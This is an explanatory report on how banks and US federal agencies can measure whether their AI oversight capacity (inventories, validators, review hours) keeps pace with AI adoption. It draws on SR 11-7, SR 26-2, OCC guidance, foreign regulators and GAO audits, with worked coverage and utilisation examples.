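# Measuring whether safety capacity keeps pace with AI adoption in an industry

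## What is being compared, and the bank rules behind the measures

Companies that use AI need people and tools to check it, monitor it in operation and repair it when it goes wrong. A firm can switch on a new AI tool in days but may need months to hire someone who can test it. Boards and regulators therefore want to know whether a firm's capacity for this work is growing as fast as its use of AI. Banks have long experience with a narrower version of this question, because US supervisors set out in 2011 how a bank should list its mathematical models, test them independently and keep testing them. Much of the practice in this field starts from that guidance.

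An AI system here means a deployed tool that uses AI for a stated purpose, so one underlying model may serve many systems. Suppose a firm has 100 AI systems and ten people who check them, and a year later it has 200 systems and eleven checkers. AI use has doubled while the team has grown by a tenth, so each checker covers about 18 systems instead of ten.

These two growth rates can leave the firm with more spare checking time or too little, depending on how much checking the new systems need. Suppose each of the original systems needs 120 hours of checking a year, or 12,000 hours in all, and each checker can give 1,500 hours. If the 100 new systems summarise internal meetings and need five hours each, the work rises to 12,500 hours while the team's available time rises from 15,000 to 16,500, so its spare time grows from 3,000 hours to 4,000. If the new systems approve loans and need as much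 checking as the old ones, the work rises to 24,000 hours and the team is 7,500 hours short.

Counting hours is not enough either. The firm might buy testing software that halves the time per system, which would bring the 24,000 hours back to 12,000. The firm's safety would then depend on whether the software finds the faults that people used to find.

### Adoption and safety capacity

Adoption is how much AI a firm has in use, and it has three parts. The first is the number of systems, which is the easiest to report and the least informative. The second is materiality, which is how much a system matters, judged by its purpose and the size of what depends on it. The third is autonomy, the system's freedom to act without a person. If a bank retires forty small drafting tools and lets one agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) release payments, it has fewer systems, but its AI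 is harder to control.

Technical sophistication is a poor measure of any of this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, lists similar things a supervisor needs to know about an AI tool: whether the bank uses it for material tasks, how many employees have access to it, and whether it directly affects customers, as a credit decision does.

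Safety capacity is the people, tools, time and authority available to find, limit and correct faults in AI systems. Authority is the easiest of these for firms to leave out when they measure capacity. A reviewer who cannot delay a launch adds to the hours counted but provides very little control.

Measures of capacity fall into inputs, activities and outcomes. Inputs include staff, budgets and software licences, and a firm can double them without catching one more fault. Activities are the work staff do, such as reviewing alerts or completing validations (expert checks, independent of the developer, of whether a system works for its intended use). Activity counts are more informative, but a team under pressure can complete more validations by making each one shallower. Outcomes are faults caught and harm avoided. They matter most but are hard to assess, because a rise in faults caught may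 come from sharper checks or from worse systems, and nobody can observe harm that did not happen. A firm that reports only one kind of measure can show progress while its control gets worse.

### Model risk management from 2011

Banks use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much a portfolio could lose in a recession, or which payments look like fraud. An error in such a model is repeated across every loan or payment the model assesses. Model risk management is the bank practice of listing, testing, monitoring and governing models whose errors could cause losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out the practice in joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

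When a bank builds a model, for example one that predicts defaults on car loans, the developers write down what the model is for, choose the data and the method, and test the result on loans the model has not seen. A validator who did not build the model and gains nothing from its launch then assesses whether the design makes sense for car loans, compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did, and checks how the bank plans to monitor the model in use. The bank enters the model in an inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. At least once a year after that, the bank reviews whether the model still works as intended and whether its validation is enough.

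The 2011 guidance is based on the principle of "effective challenge", which it defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. The agencies said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need a reason to examine the model closely, which they lack if their bonus depends on its launch. They also need to understand the model and have enough standing in the bank that the business side has to respond. The number of validators gives some indication of competence but almost no indication of incentives or influence.

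SR 11-7 made capacity easier to measure. The inventory defined what to count, validation provided a recognisable unit of work, and the yearly review set a due date, which is needed to tell whether control work is late.

### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps much of SR 11-7's vocabulary, including effective challenge, validation and the inventory. It changes who the guidance is for, how much weight it carries and which AI it covers.

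The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if its business goes beyond ordinary community banking. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories.

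Under SR 26-2, how much oversight a model needs depends mostly on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, and a bank can measure it in money, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgement, and the agencies generally treat models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as riskier than others. For a model it considers immaterial, the bank may do little more than identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. Material models warrant fuller and stricter oversight.

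The rules no longer call for a yearly review. The timing and frequency of validation now depend on the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes, and practical constraints. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may use it before validation if it pays closer attention to the model's limits, for instance by restricting its use. This flexibility is sensible for a bank with hundreds of trivial models, but it makes measurement harder, because a bank that sets its own review dates can shrink its overdue list by moving them.

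The guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for noncompliance alone, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The most relevant exclusion in SR 26-2 is a footnote that leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. SR 26-2 still covers statistical models and other kinds of AI. A bank still has to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems under its general risk management, but without using SR 26-2. The exclusion also affects which systems appear in a bank's model count.

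According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, the revision draws on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Bowman, speaking for herself, adds that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She wants other governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI in ways that encourage innovation. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts the official explanation that the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework but still needs governance.

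If speed is the obstacle, looser guidance would probably follow, but if the old rules had spread too far, the gap could be permanent. Neither reason shows that generative and agentic systems need less checking than a default model does.

### What followed for generative and agentic AI

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It had not appeared by early December, so its questions are not yet public. Neither the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), through December 2, nor its *2026 news releases* (2026), through November 18, include it. Separately, the agencies asked for comment in September on proposed guidance about third-party risk, which bears on AI systems that banks buy from outside suppliers.

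The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, gives the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence". The term comes from a recent executive order and covers what US law had until then called artificial intelligence, so the framework concerns ordinary bank uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

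The OCC framework's central principle, which is close to the subject of this report, is that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Higher-consequence uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation. The wording is deliberately tentative because the framework creates no new expectations for banks and no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

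The framework does describe much of the information that a measure would need. A bank may keep a complete inventory that links each system to its owner, its autonomy and its monitoring. Internal reports may cover material uses, control exceptions and incidents. The framework also separates two kinds of human control that take very different amounts of staff time. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves an output or action before it takes effect, so staff time grows in proportion to the number of actions. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and can step in. One person can monitor thousands of actions this way, but may not monitor them well.

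Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may share data, assumptions or methods and fail together. The OCC's framework explicitly sets no requirement to aggregate AI risk, and it instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. A bank can therefore follow both texts without ever assessing the combined risk of its generative and agentic systems, even though many of them may run on the same underlying model.

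*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October, based on unnamed sources, that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. State regulators matter more for smaller banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

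### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its model risk principles, SS1/23, since May 17, 2024. They cover banks permitted to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital and, unlike their American counterpart, do not exclude generative AI.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

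The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025, with a twelve-month transition period after it issues the final text. The guidelines would cover generative AI and agents, and the authority would ask financial firms to keep an AI inventory and assess the materiality of each use.

A bank that operates in New York, Toronto and Singapore could therefore cover the same customer-service agent under its formal AI or model risk programme in two of those cities but not the third.

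### Operational resilience

Model risk management checks whether a model is right, while operational resilience deals with how long customers can go without a service. UK regulators have the most developed operational resilience rules. Since March 31, 2022, they have required banks to identify their important business services, meaning those whose disruption could seriously harm customers, the bank or the financial system. For each service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption it can accept. Banks had until March 31, 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible conditions.

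Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of six hours for disruption to card payments, and its AI fraud filter starts refusing legitimate purchases. Staff notice after two hours and take three more to switch the filter off and move to manual screening, so the service recovers in five hours, within the tolerance. The next year the bank, satisfied with the filter, disbands most of the manual team. The same fault now takes two hours to notice and seven to work around, so recovery takes nine hours and exceeds the tolerance. The ratio of validators to AI systems does not show this decline, because the bank still has the same number of each.

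Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pushing banks to improve their recovery plans, out of concern that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had feared. In the United States, Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework says a bank "may" test detection, containment, suspension and fallback for its more consequential or autonomous systems. Banks in all these places must also report serious incidents to their regulators, though the deadlines differ. These reports give supervisors a record of failures that does not depend on a bank's own view of its controls.

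### No numerical ratio

None of the guidance described here sets a ratio of control capacity to AI use. SR 11-7 called for a yearly review but set no number of validators per model. The best-known figure in SR 26-2, the $30 billion threshold, sorts banks by size. The closest SR 26-2 comes to a resource requirement is a remark that a bank's procedures should specify what it allocates to monitoring and control. SS1/23 and E-23 call for adequate resources and expertise, and the Singapore proposal calls for sufficient capability and capacity, but none of them gives a number. The OCC's November framework sets no enforceable standards. An impact tolerance is a number, but it measures time, and the bank chooses it.

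There is a decent case for leaving the ratio out. The agencies say in SR 26-2 that practices that work at one bank may fail at another with different risks. The example of the firm with 200 systems and eleven checkers supports this, since the same ratio came with ample spare capacity in one version and a serious shortage in the other. A fixed rule, such as one validator for every twenty systems, would also encourage banks to merge inventory entries until they complied.

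The drawback is that each bank has to create its own measure. It can estimate the hours needed for the checks its policy requires at each level of materiality, then compare the total with the hours its staff can supply. This works within one bank as long as the policy stays the same. It is much weaker for comparing banks, because a bank with a less demanding policy will show more spare capacity than a stricter one with the same staff and the same AI.

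## Counting the AI in use

A bank has to list its AI systems before it can estimate how many hours of checking they need. If the list leaves out a fifth of the systems, the estimate leaves out their hours too, and the bank looks better staffed than it is. Inventory coverage is the share of AI systems in use that appear in the firm's official register.

The US government provides a large public test of such registers. An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Congress later wrote this requirement into law, and auditors have checked several of the lists.

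### What counts as one entry

Suppose a bank licenses one language model and uses it to summarise complaints, draft letters to customers and block suspicious payments. A register of models would list this once, and a register of uses would list it three times. Counting uses is better for controlling risk, because a model that is harmless when it summarises complaints may do damage when it blocks payments, so each use needs its own test. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies likewise advise banks to consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original application.

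US agencies also count uses of AI, following rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its work.

People can still disagree about where one use ends and the next begins. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, disagreed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, about this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an IRS tool that first selected tax returns for research audits and now also helps two other units choose whom to audit for noncompliance. The IRS listed all of this as one entry because the goal was similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the tool now affected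 different groups of taxpayers, with different risks. They also disagreed about an entry that combined a program for translating old computer code with a chatbot for asking questions about the code. The IRS called this one scenario, but the two tools ran independently.

GAO's approach makes the register longer but more useful for control. If staff could switch off one tool and leave the other running, each can fail separately, and a single entry has no obvious place to record the failure of just one. The same test works for agents. Five hundred copies of an agent with the same instructions and permissions can share an entry that states the number of copies, but a version that can also issue refunds needs its own entry.

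AI features inside commercial software are harder to count, because one office suite may contain a dozen of them. OMB lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, including meeting summaries and email sorting, unless a use is "high-impact". A use is high-impact, roughly, if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Collective reporting saves a lot of pointless paperwork, but the 20 uses also include generating code and managing security controls, where mistakes can spread into important systems.

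A collective entry in a register should at least state how many people use the tool, because a register that counts only uses would show the same total whether each chatbot had ten users or 10,000. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

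### What each entry records

SR 26-2 calls only for an inventory with enough information to understand model risks individually and together. OMB's 2025 form is much more specific. It covers the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, stage of development, supplier and use of personal data. For high-impact uses in full operation, agencies must also report on testing, independent review, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals.

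A bank could start from the same fields and add the system's owner, the business units that rely on it, the amount of business exposed to it and the date of its last validation. The bank also needs to record the underlying model, so that it can find every system that depends on that model if the supplier changes or withdraws it.

An inventory should record each system's permissions in a separate field, since an "assistant" may hold credentials that let it move money. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked whether the riskier systems could act without direct human involvement in ways that significantly affected rights or safety. The 2025 form dropped this question, even though agents are spreading.

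The register should record when work on each system began, when it went live, when staff registered it and when they retired it. The gap between going live and registration shows how long the system ran without appearing in any count. Each entry also needs a permanent identifier. OMB tells agencies to list a retired use for one more year and never to reuse its identifier, but some agencies have no identifiers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) had to match entries by agency and name, and could pair only a little over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

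Entries in a register can be incomplete even when the form is long. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk controls. These systems count towards coverage even though the register contains little information about whether anyone controls them.

### Finding unregistered systems

A bank can look for missing systems in five main places, each with its own gaps.

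| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records | Products and subscriptions the firm pays for | Free tools, features added after the sale, contracts that never mention AI |
| Network logs | Traffic from company devices to known AI services | Personal phones on mobile networks, AI on a supplier's own servers |
| Code repositories | Systems the firm's developers build, through the AI services and libraries they call | Bought tools, agents that staff assemble without writing code |
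| Supplier declarations | AI inside bought products | AI from the supplier's own suppliers, changes since the last declaration |
| Staff interviews | What people use a tool for and how far they rely on it | AI that staff do not recognise or do not want to admit to |

Most of these searches can miss AI inside bought software. Suppose a bank bought a document-storage product in 2022, and the supplier adds an AI search feature in a routine update four years later. The bank signs no new contract and writes no new code, and its network logs show the same traffic to the same supplier as before. Only the supplier or an observant user can report the change.

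This gap can be serious at an agency like the IRS, where about 80% of AI uses involve contractors to some degree. The IRS's register omitted the AI, including biometric technology, that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me used AI. The register also omitted several contracted tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The investigators knew about the IRS's AI rules but did not realise the rules covered contracted tools.

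Searching old contracts for words such as "AI" helps only partly because, according to IRS purchasing officials, contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology. An official who had tried keyword searches still thought them feasible, and GAO suggested asking the AI governance team for better search terms. The IRS also had contract software with an AI search function, which was listed on the register. In May 2025, the agency had no plans to use the software for this purpose and had not examined thousands of contracting documents.

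In new contracts, a bank can require suppliers to declare any AI in a product and to give notice before adding or changing it. OMB has told agencies to require disclosure where appropriate. But suppliers can declare only the AI they know about, and SR 26-2 warns that they may withhold code, data or methods that a bank would have for its own models.

### Staff use of personal accounts

When a bank employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal phone, the bank's purchasing records, code and supplier files don't show it. Nor do its network logs if the phone uses a mobile network. Blocking chatbots on company computers may lead staff to use them more on their phones, so a fall in logged traffic is weak evidence that staff have stopped using chatbots.

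The remaining source is the staff themselves, who may fear punishment. An anonymous survey helps, especially if it asks about particular tasks in the past week. For more protection, the bank can have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't show that any one person uses a personal account for work, but the bank can still estimate how many do. If 60% of staff answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff use personal accounts for work.

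The bank cannot simply add an estimate of how many people use unapproved AI tools to a count of systems. It can instead create an entry for each significant task, such as "drafting replies to complaints with unapproved chatbots", and record the estimated number of users. Offering an approved tool for the same task would make some of this use visible to the bank.

### Estimating coverage

A bank cannot calculate coverage from its register alone, because it doesn't know how many systems the register is missing. It can estimate coverage with a second, independent search, or sweep. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

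Suppose a bank's register lists 400 AI systems. A separate team searches for AI without consulting the register and finds 200 systems, 160 of which are on the register. The register's coverage is therefore about 160 / 200, or 80%.

If the register holds 80% of all systems, and that 80% is 400 systems, the total is 400 / 0.8 = 500. The general formula is

estimated total = register entries × sweep finds / systems on both lists

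which here gives 400 × 200 / 160 = 500. The two lists together contain 440 different systems, so the bank should expect another 60 that appear on neither.

If the sweep is a random sample of 200, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence range extends roughly two standard errors on each side, from about 74 to 86%, which corresponds to a total of between 465 and 540 systems. In practice, the team would probably pick departments at random and search each one thoroughly. Systems in the same department tend to be alike in whether anyone registered them, so the real range would be wider.

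Both lists may also miss the same systems, which is a more serious problem that the range does not account for. Suppose the bank has another 100 systems that staff run through personal accounts, and neither the register nor the sweep can detect them. The sweep still finds 200 systems, and 160 of them still match the register, so the estimate stays at 80%. But the true total is 600, so true coverage is 400 / 600, or 67%. A milder version of this problem is hard to avoid, because any method will find a large credit model with its own budget more easily than a small agent that one analyst built.

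The sweep should use different sources from those used to build the register. If the bank built its register from purchasing records, a sweep of purchasing records will overstate the register's coverage. The bank can check for this by calculating coverage separately for each source. If the register has 90% of the systems found in purchasing records but only half of those found in interviews, the higher figure probably reflects how the bank built the register.

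Other mistakes make coverage look too low. A sweep that concentrates on departments with a reputation for poor registration will find more gaps than a random one. Systems can also look missing because they are registered under other names. If that explains 10 of the 40 apparently missing systems, the register includes 170 of the 200 systems found, and coverage is 85%, not 80%.

Old entries inflate the estimated total but don't affect coverage. If 40 of the 400 registered systems are no longer in use, the register holds only 360 live systems. With coverage still at 80%, the estimated total falls from 500 to 450. The bank should remove retired entries before calculating the total.

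### Weighting by materiality and autonomy

Coverage of 80% is tolerable if the missing systems summarise meetings, but alarming if they approve loans. The bank can calculate coverage for each level of materiality, but this soon leaves few systems to count at each level. If the sweep finds 20 highly material systems and the register lists 16 of them, coverage is 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 58 to 92%. It makes more sense to search every business line that could have a highly material system and to sample only the rest.

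A bank can also use weights to track adoption over time, but the trend can depend on the weights it chooses. It might give each system 1, 3 or 10 points for low, medium or high materiality, then multiply by 1 if a person approves every action, 2 if a person monitors the system and 3 if it runs without either. The bank described earlier replaced forty drafting tools with one payment agent. The drafting tools scored 1 point each, or 40 in all, and if the agent runs unsupervised, it scores 10 × 3 = 30. The total falls by a quarter even though the risk has grown, and a plain count would also fall. If high materiality earned 20 points instead of 10, the total would rise to 60.

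The bank chooses these weights by judgement, so it should keep them fixed from quarter to quarter and never report the weighted total alone. A grid of counts by materiality and autonomy is harder to misread than the total. It would show forty fewer systems in the safest corner and one more in the most dangerous.

### Changes of definition

A register of AI systems can shrink while AI use grows. Suppose a bank has 100 systems, 30 of them generative. Over a year it adds 10 statistical models and 30 generative tools, for a total of 140. It then removes the generative systems from its register to match SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI, and reports the remaining 80. The reported count falls by 20% even though the number of systems in use rose by 40%.

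Changing definitions have both raised and lowered the federal counts. NASA was one of the two agencies with the most AI uses in fiscal 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). NASA reported only 18 uses in 2024, then 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that the 2025 list included research and development projects it had previously left out. OMB's 2024 rules exempted most research and development. Its 2025 rules exempt basic and applied research but include work to develop particular applications for an agency's own use. OMB also required agencies to list every regression model, a common kind of statistical formula, in 2023 but not in 2024.

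The label for risky systems changed as well. In 2024, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. In 2025, the "high-impact" label applied only where AI was "the principal basis" for such outcomes. The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the list fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Of the uses Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept a risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained one. The 32 included some systems that sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies removed the label because, they said, the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

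Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the new test was "extremely narrow". That is a good objection to using the test for measurement, whether or not any agency tried to avoid the label. A system can influence thousands of decisions without being the main basis for any of them, and someone still has to check it.

A bank that changes a definition can keep its figures comparable by counting under both the old and new definitions for at least one year. It should also list every entry it removes or downgrades, with the reason. The Department of Homeland Security did this only partly when it revised its AI inventory in July 2026. It explained one downgrade but not another, and it gave no reason for deleting a customer-service tool that had been live since December 2024 (FedScoop, *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*,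 2026).

### Growth in the federal counts

The latest federal edition, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth at 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings puts it at 69%. The rates differ mainly because several agencies missed the 2024 deadline, and the 2024 total later rose to 2,133, as FedScoop reported. The lower rate is better because the higher one counts uses that were reported late for 2024 as new in 2025.

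NASA's change in reporting accounts for 407 of the 1,478 uses added since the revised 2024 total. Without NASA, the count grew by about 51%. Among the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or still in development. About 9% of the whole list had been retired. The list omits the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. The Defense Department separately reported 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

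Even so, real growth is likely to be substantial. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported uses across 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative uses from 32 to 282. Changes in reporting may explain part of the ninefold rise in generative uses, but these tools also became much easier for agencies to obtain during that period.

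### What the auditors found

GAO's 2023 audit covered 20 agencies that had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five agencies gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two lists included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

More recent audits of single agencies show that the problems have persisted. The Small Business Administration published no list for 2021 through 2024 and issued its first, with seven uses, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the DHS inspector general found 13 uses that staff had documented at least a year late. The department's July 2026 revised list showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews, listed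 in January as not yet deployed, had been live since June 2025.

The IRS audit is the most useful for measuring coverage because it gives dates. The agency's count rose from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but much of that increase seems to have come from the IRS discovering AI it already had. Another 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but did not enter the internal register until 2023 or later. Adding them to the original 10 gives about 53, so the first list covered roughly a fifth of the uses now known to have existed then, and use grew by a factor of about 2.4 rather than nearly 13. These figures are rough because the first list was public and could leave out sensitive uses, and because the definition of AI changed in the meantime.

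GAO also found at least one fault in 62 of the June 2025 entries. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. The auditors looked for missing systems by reviewing documents and interviewing the officials responsible. The criminal investigators alone planned to add seven uses, which would put coverage in June 2025 at no more than about 95%. A targeted search like this can show that a register is incomplete, but measuring how much is missing would require a random sweep.

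The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy makes clearer when the rules apply to AI from outside suppliers. Staffing is the harder problem. The team that runs the register lost more than three quarters of its people in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews, which required long conversations with the owners of each system. By May of that year, the team was accepting entries that gave only a name, a contact and a business unit, while other parts of the IRS were planning to use more AI.

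## Comparing the workload with the staff and tools available

A common measure of safety staffing is the number of AI systems per validator. If the bank whose register lists 400 AI systems employs 20 validators, the ratio is 20 systems per validator. It rises to 23 if the bank adds 60 systems in a quarter without hiring more validators.

The ratio leaves out how much work the systems need, as it did for the firm with 200 systems and eleven checkers. If a first validation takes 20 hours for a low-materiality system and 300 hours for a high-materiality one, validating sixty systems could take anywhere from 1,200 to 18,000 hours, depending on how many are high-materiality.

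### Workload and utilisation

Workload is the hours of control work that the AI in use requires in a period. It has four main parts:

- validating new systems before they go live
- reviewing existing systems on schedule
- retesting systems after changes, such as a new version of the underlying model or a new permission
- investigating incidents and testing the repairs

For each part, the bank multiplies the number of items at each level of materiality by the average hours per item, then adds up the results. Utilisation is the workload divided by the hours of control work available in the same period:

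utilisation = workload / (validators × hours each can give)

Above 100%, the team cannot finish the work due in the period. Work can also run late below 100%, because it arrives unevenly.

The bank should take the hours per item from timesheets and use the mean rather than the median. Suppose eight of last year's ten high-materiality validations took 200 hours each and the other two took 700. The median is 200 hours, but the mean is 300. A plan that allowed 200 hours for each new system would miss a third of the expected work. Once the bank has set these figures, it should change them only for a stated reason. Otherwise, if validators under pressure start checking less and finish 300-hour validations in 240 hours, the calculated workload will fall and the team will look less busy.

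Counting all the hours staff work overstates their capacity for validation. A validator may work 480 hours in a quarter but have only 350 left for validation after training, meetings and administration. With a quarterly workload of 6,720 hours, a team of 20 has a utilisation of 70% based on total working hours and 96% based on hours available for validation.

Staff outside the validation team also do control work, especially when a person must approve an AI system's output. In a survey by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, 71% of respondents said their institutions used this kind of human review to control AI, by far the most common method. If an agent proposes 1,000 payments every working day and an employee spends one minute on each, the approvals take about 1,050 hours a quarter, as many as three validators can supply. The bank should compare these hours with the approvers'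 available time in a separate calculation, because spare validators do not help an overloaded payments desk.

### One quarter at the example bank

Of the bank's 400 systems, 40 are high, 120 medium and 240 low in materiality. The bank reviews high-materiality systems every year, medium ones every two years and low ones every four years, so 10 high, 15 medium and 15 low systems come up for review in an average quarter. It also adds 60 new systems in the first quarter.

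| Materiality | Systems at start | New systems | Hours per new system | Reviews due | Hours per review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 | 300 | 10 | 150 | 3,300 |
| Medium | 120 | 18 | 100 | 15 | 50 | 2,550 |
| Low | 240 | 36 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 870 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | | 40 | | 6,720 |

New systems take 4,320 hours and reviews take 2,400, for a total of 6,720. The 20 validators have 350 hours each, or 7,000 in all, so the work takes up 96% of their available time. High-materiality systems are a tenth of the register but account for almost half the work.

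These figures exclude changes and incidents, for which the team has only 280 spare hours. If a supplier withdraws a version of its language model and five high-materiality systems each need 80 hours of retesting, the extra 400 hours take utilisation to 102%.

The result also depends on how often the bank chooses to review its systems. If it reviewed every system once a year, as SR 11-7 recommended, reviews would take 3,600 hours and utilisation would be 113%. SR 26-2 allows longer intervals, so the bank could lower utilisation from 113% to 96% by changing its review policy, without adding staff or using less AI.

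Many banks would welcome longer review intervals. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports complaints that scarce staff are validating models of limited importance. In ProSight's survey, which predates SR 26-2, more than half of respondents reviewed even their lower tiers every 12 months. But in the example, only 450 of the 1,200 hours saved by longer intervals come from low-materiality systems. The other 750 come from medium systems, where skipping a review is harder to justify.

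The mix of systems matters even more. A 2024 survey by the Risk Management Association (RMA) covered 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. They reported an average of 175 models, split almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk. If the example bank's existing and new systems had that mix, its workload would be about 14,300 hours, twice what its team can supply. An even split may be less likely for AI systems, which include many small office tools. A bank can also reduce its calculated workload by moving systems to a lower tier, which is another reason to list every downgrade.

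### Four quarters of growth

Suppose the workload now grows by 15% a quarter and capacity by 5%, which means hiring about one validator each quarter.

| Quarter | Workload (hours) | Capacity (hours) | Utilisation | Shortfall (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,720 | 7,000 | 96% | none |
| 2 | 7,728 | 7,350 | 105% | 378 |
| 3 | 8,887 | 7,718 | 115% | 1,170 |
| 4 | 10,220 | 8,103 | 126% | 2,117 |

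The bank would need 30 validators to do the fourth quarter's work on time, and it has about 23. Utilisation rises by a factor of 1.15 / 1.05 each quarter, or about 9.5%. In general,

utilisation after *t* quarters = starting utilisation × ((1 + workload growth) / (1 + capacity growth))<sup>*t*</sup>

The starting level matters as well as the growth rates. The example bank passes 100% in the next quarter, while a bank that started at 70% with the same growth would take about four quarters, which is enough time to recruit.

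The table assumes that review work grows as fast as work on new systems, but in practice it lags because a system validated this quarter does not need a review for at least a year. If reviews stayed at 2,400 hours and only the work on new systems grew, the fourth quarter's workload would be about 8,970 hours and utilisation would be 111%. Once their reviews begin, the 60 systems from the first quarter will need an average of 360 hours of review a quarter for as long as they stay in use, slightly more than one validator's time.

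Growth of 15% a quarter is about 75% a year, close to the 69% growth in the latest federal count of AI uses, though changes in reporting inflated the federal figure. Banks report much slower growth in the number of models they have. Moody's and Risk.net surveyed 79 model risk leaders in January and February 2026 for *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*. All the banks had more models than two years earlier, but few had expanded their inventories by more than 50%: 9% in retail banking, 16% in commercial banking and 17% in investment banking. Growth of 50% over two years is about 5% a quarter.

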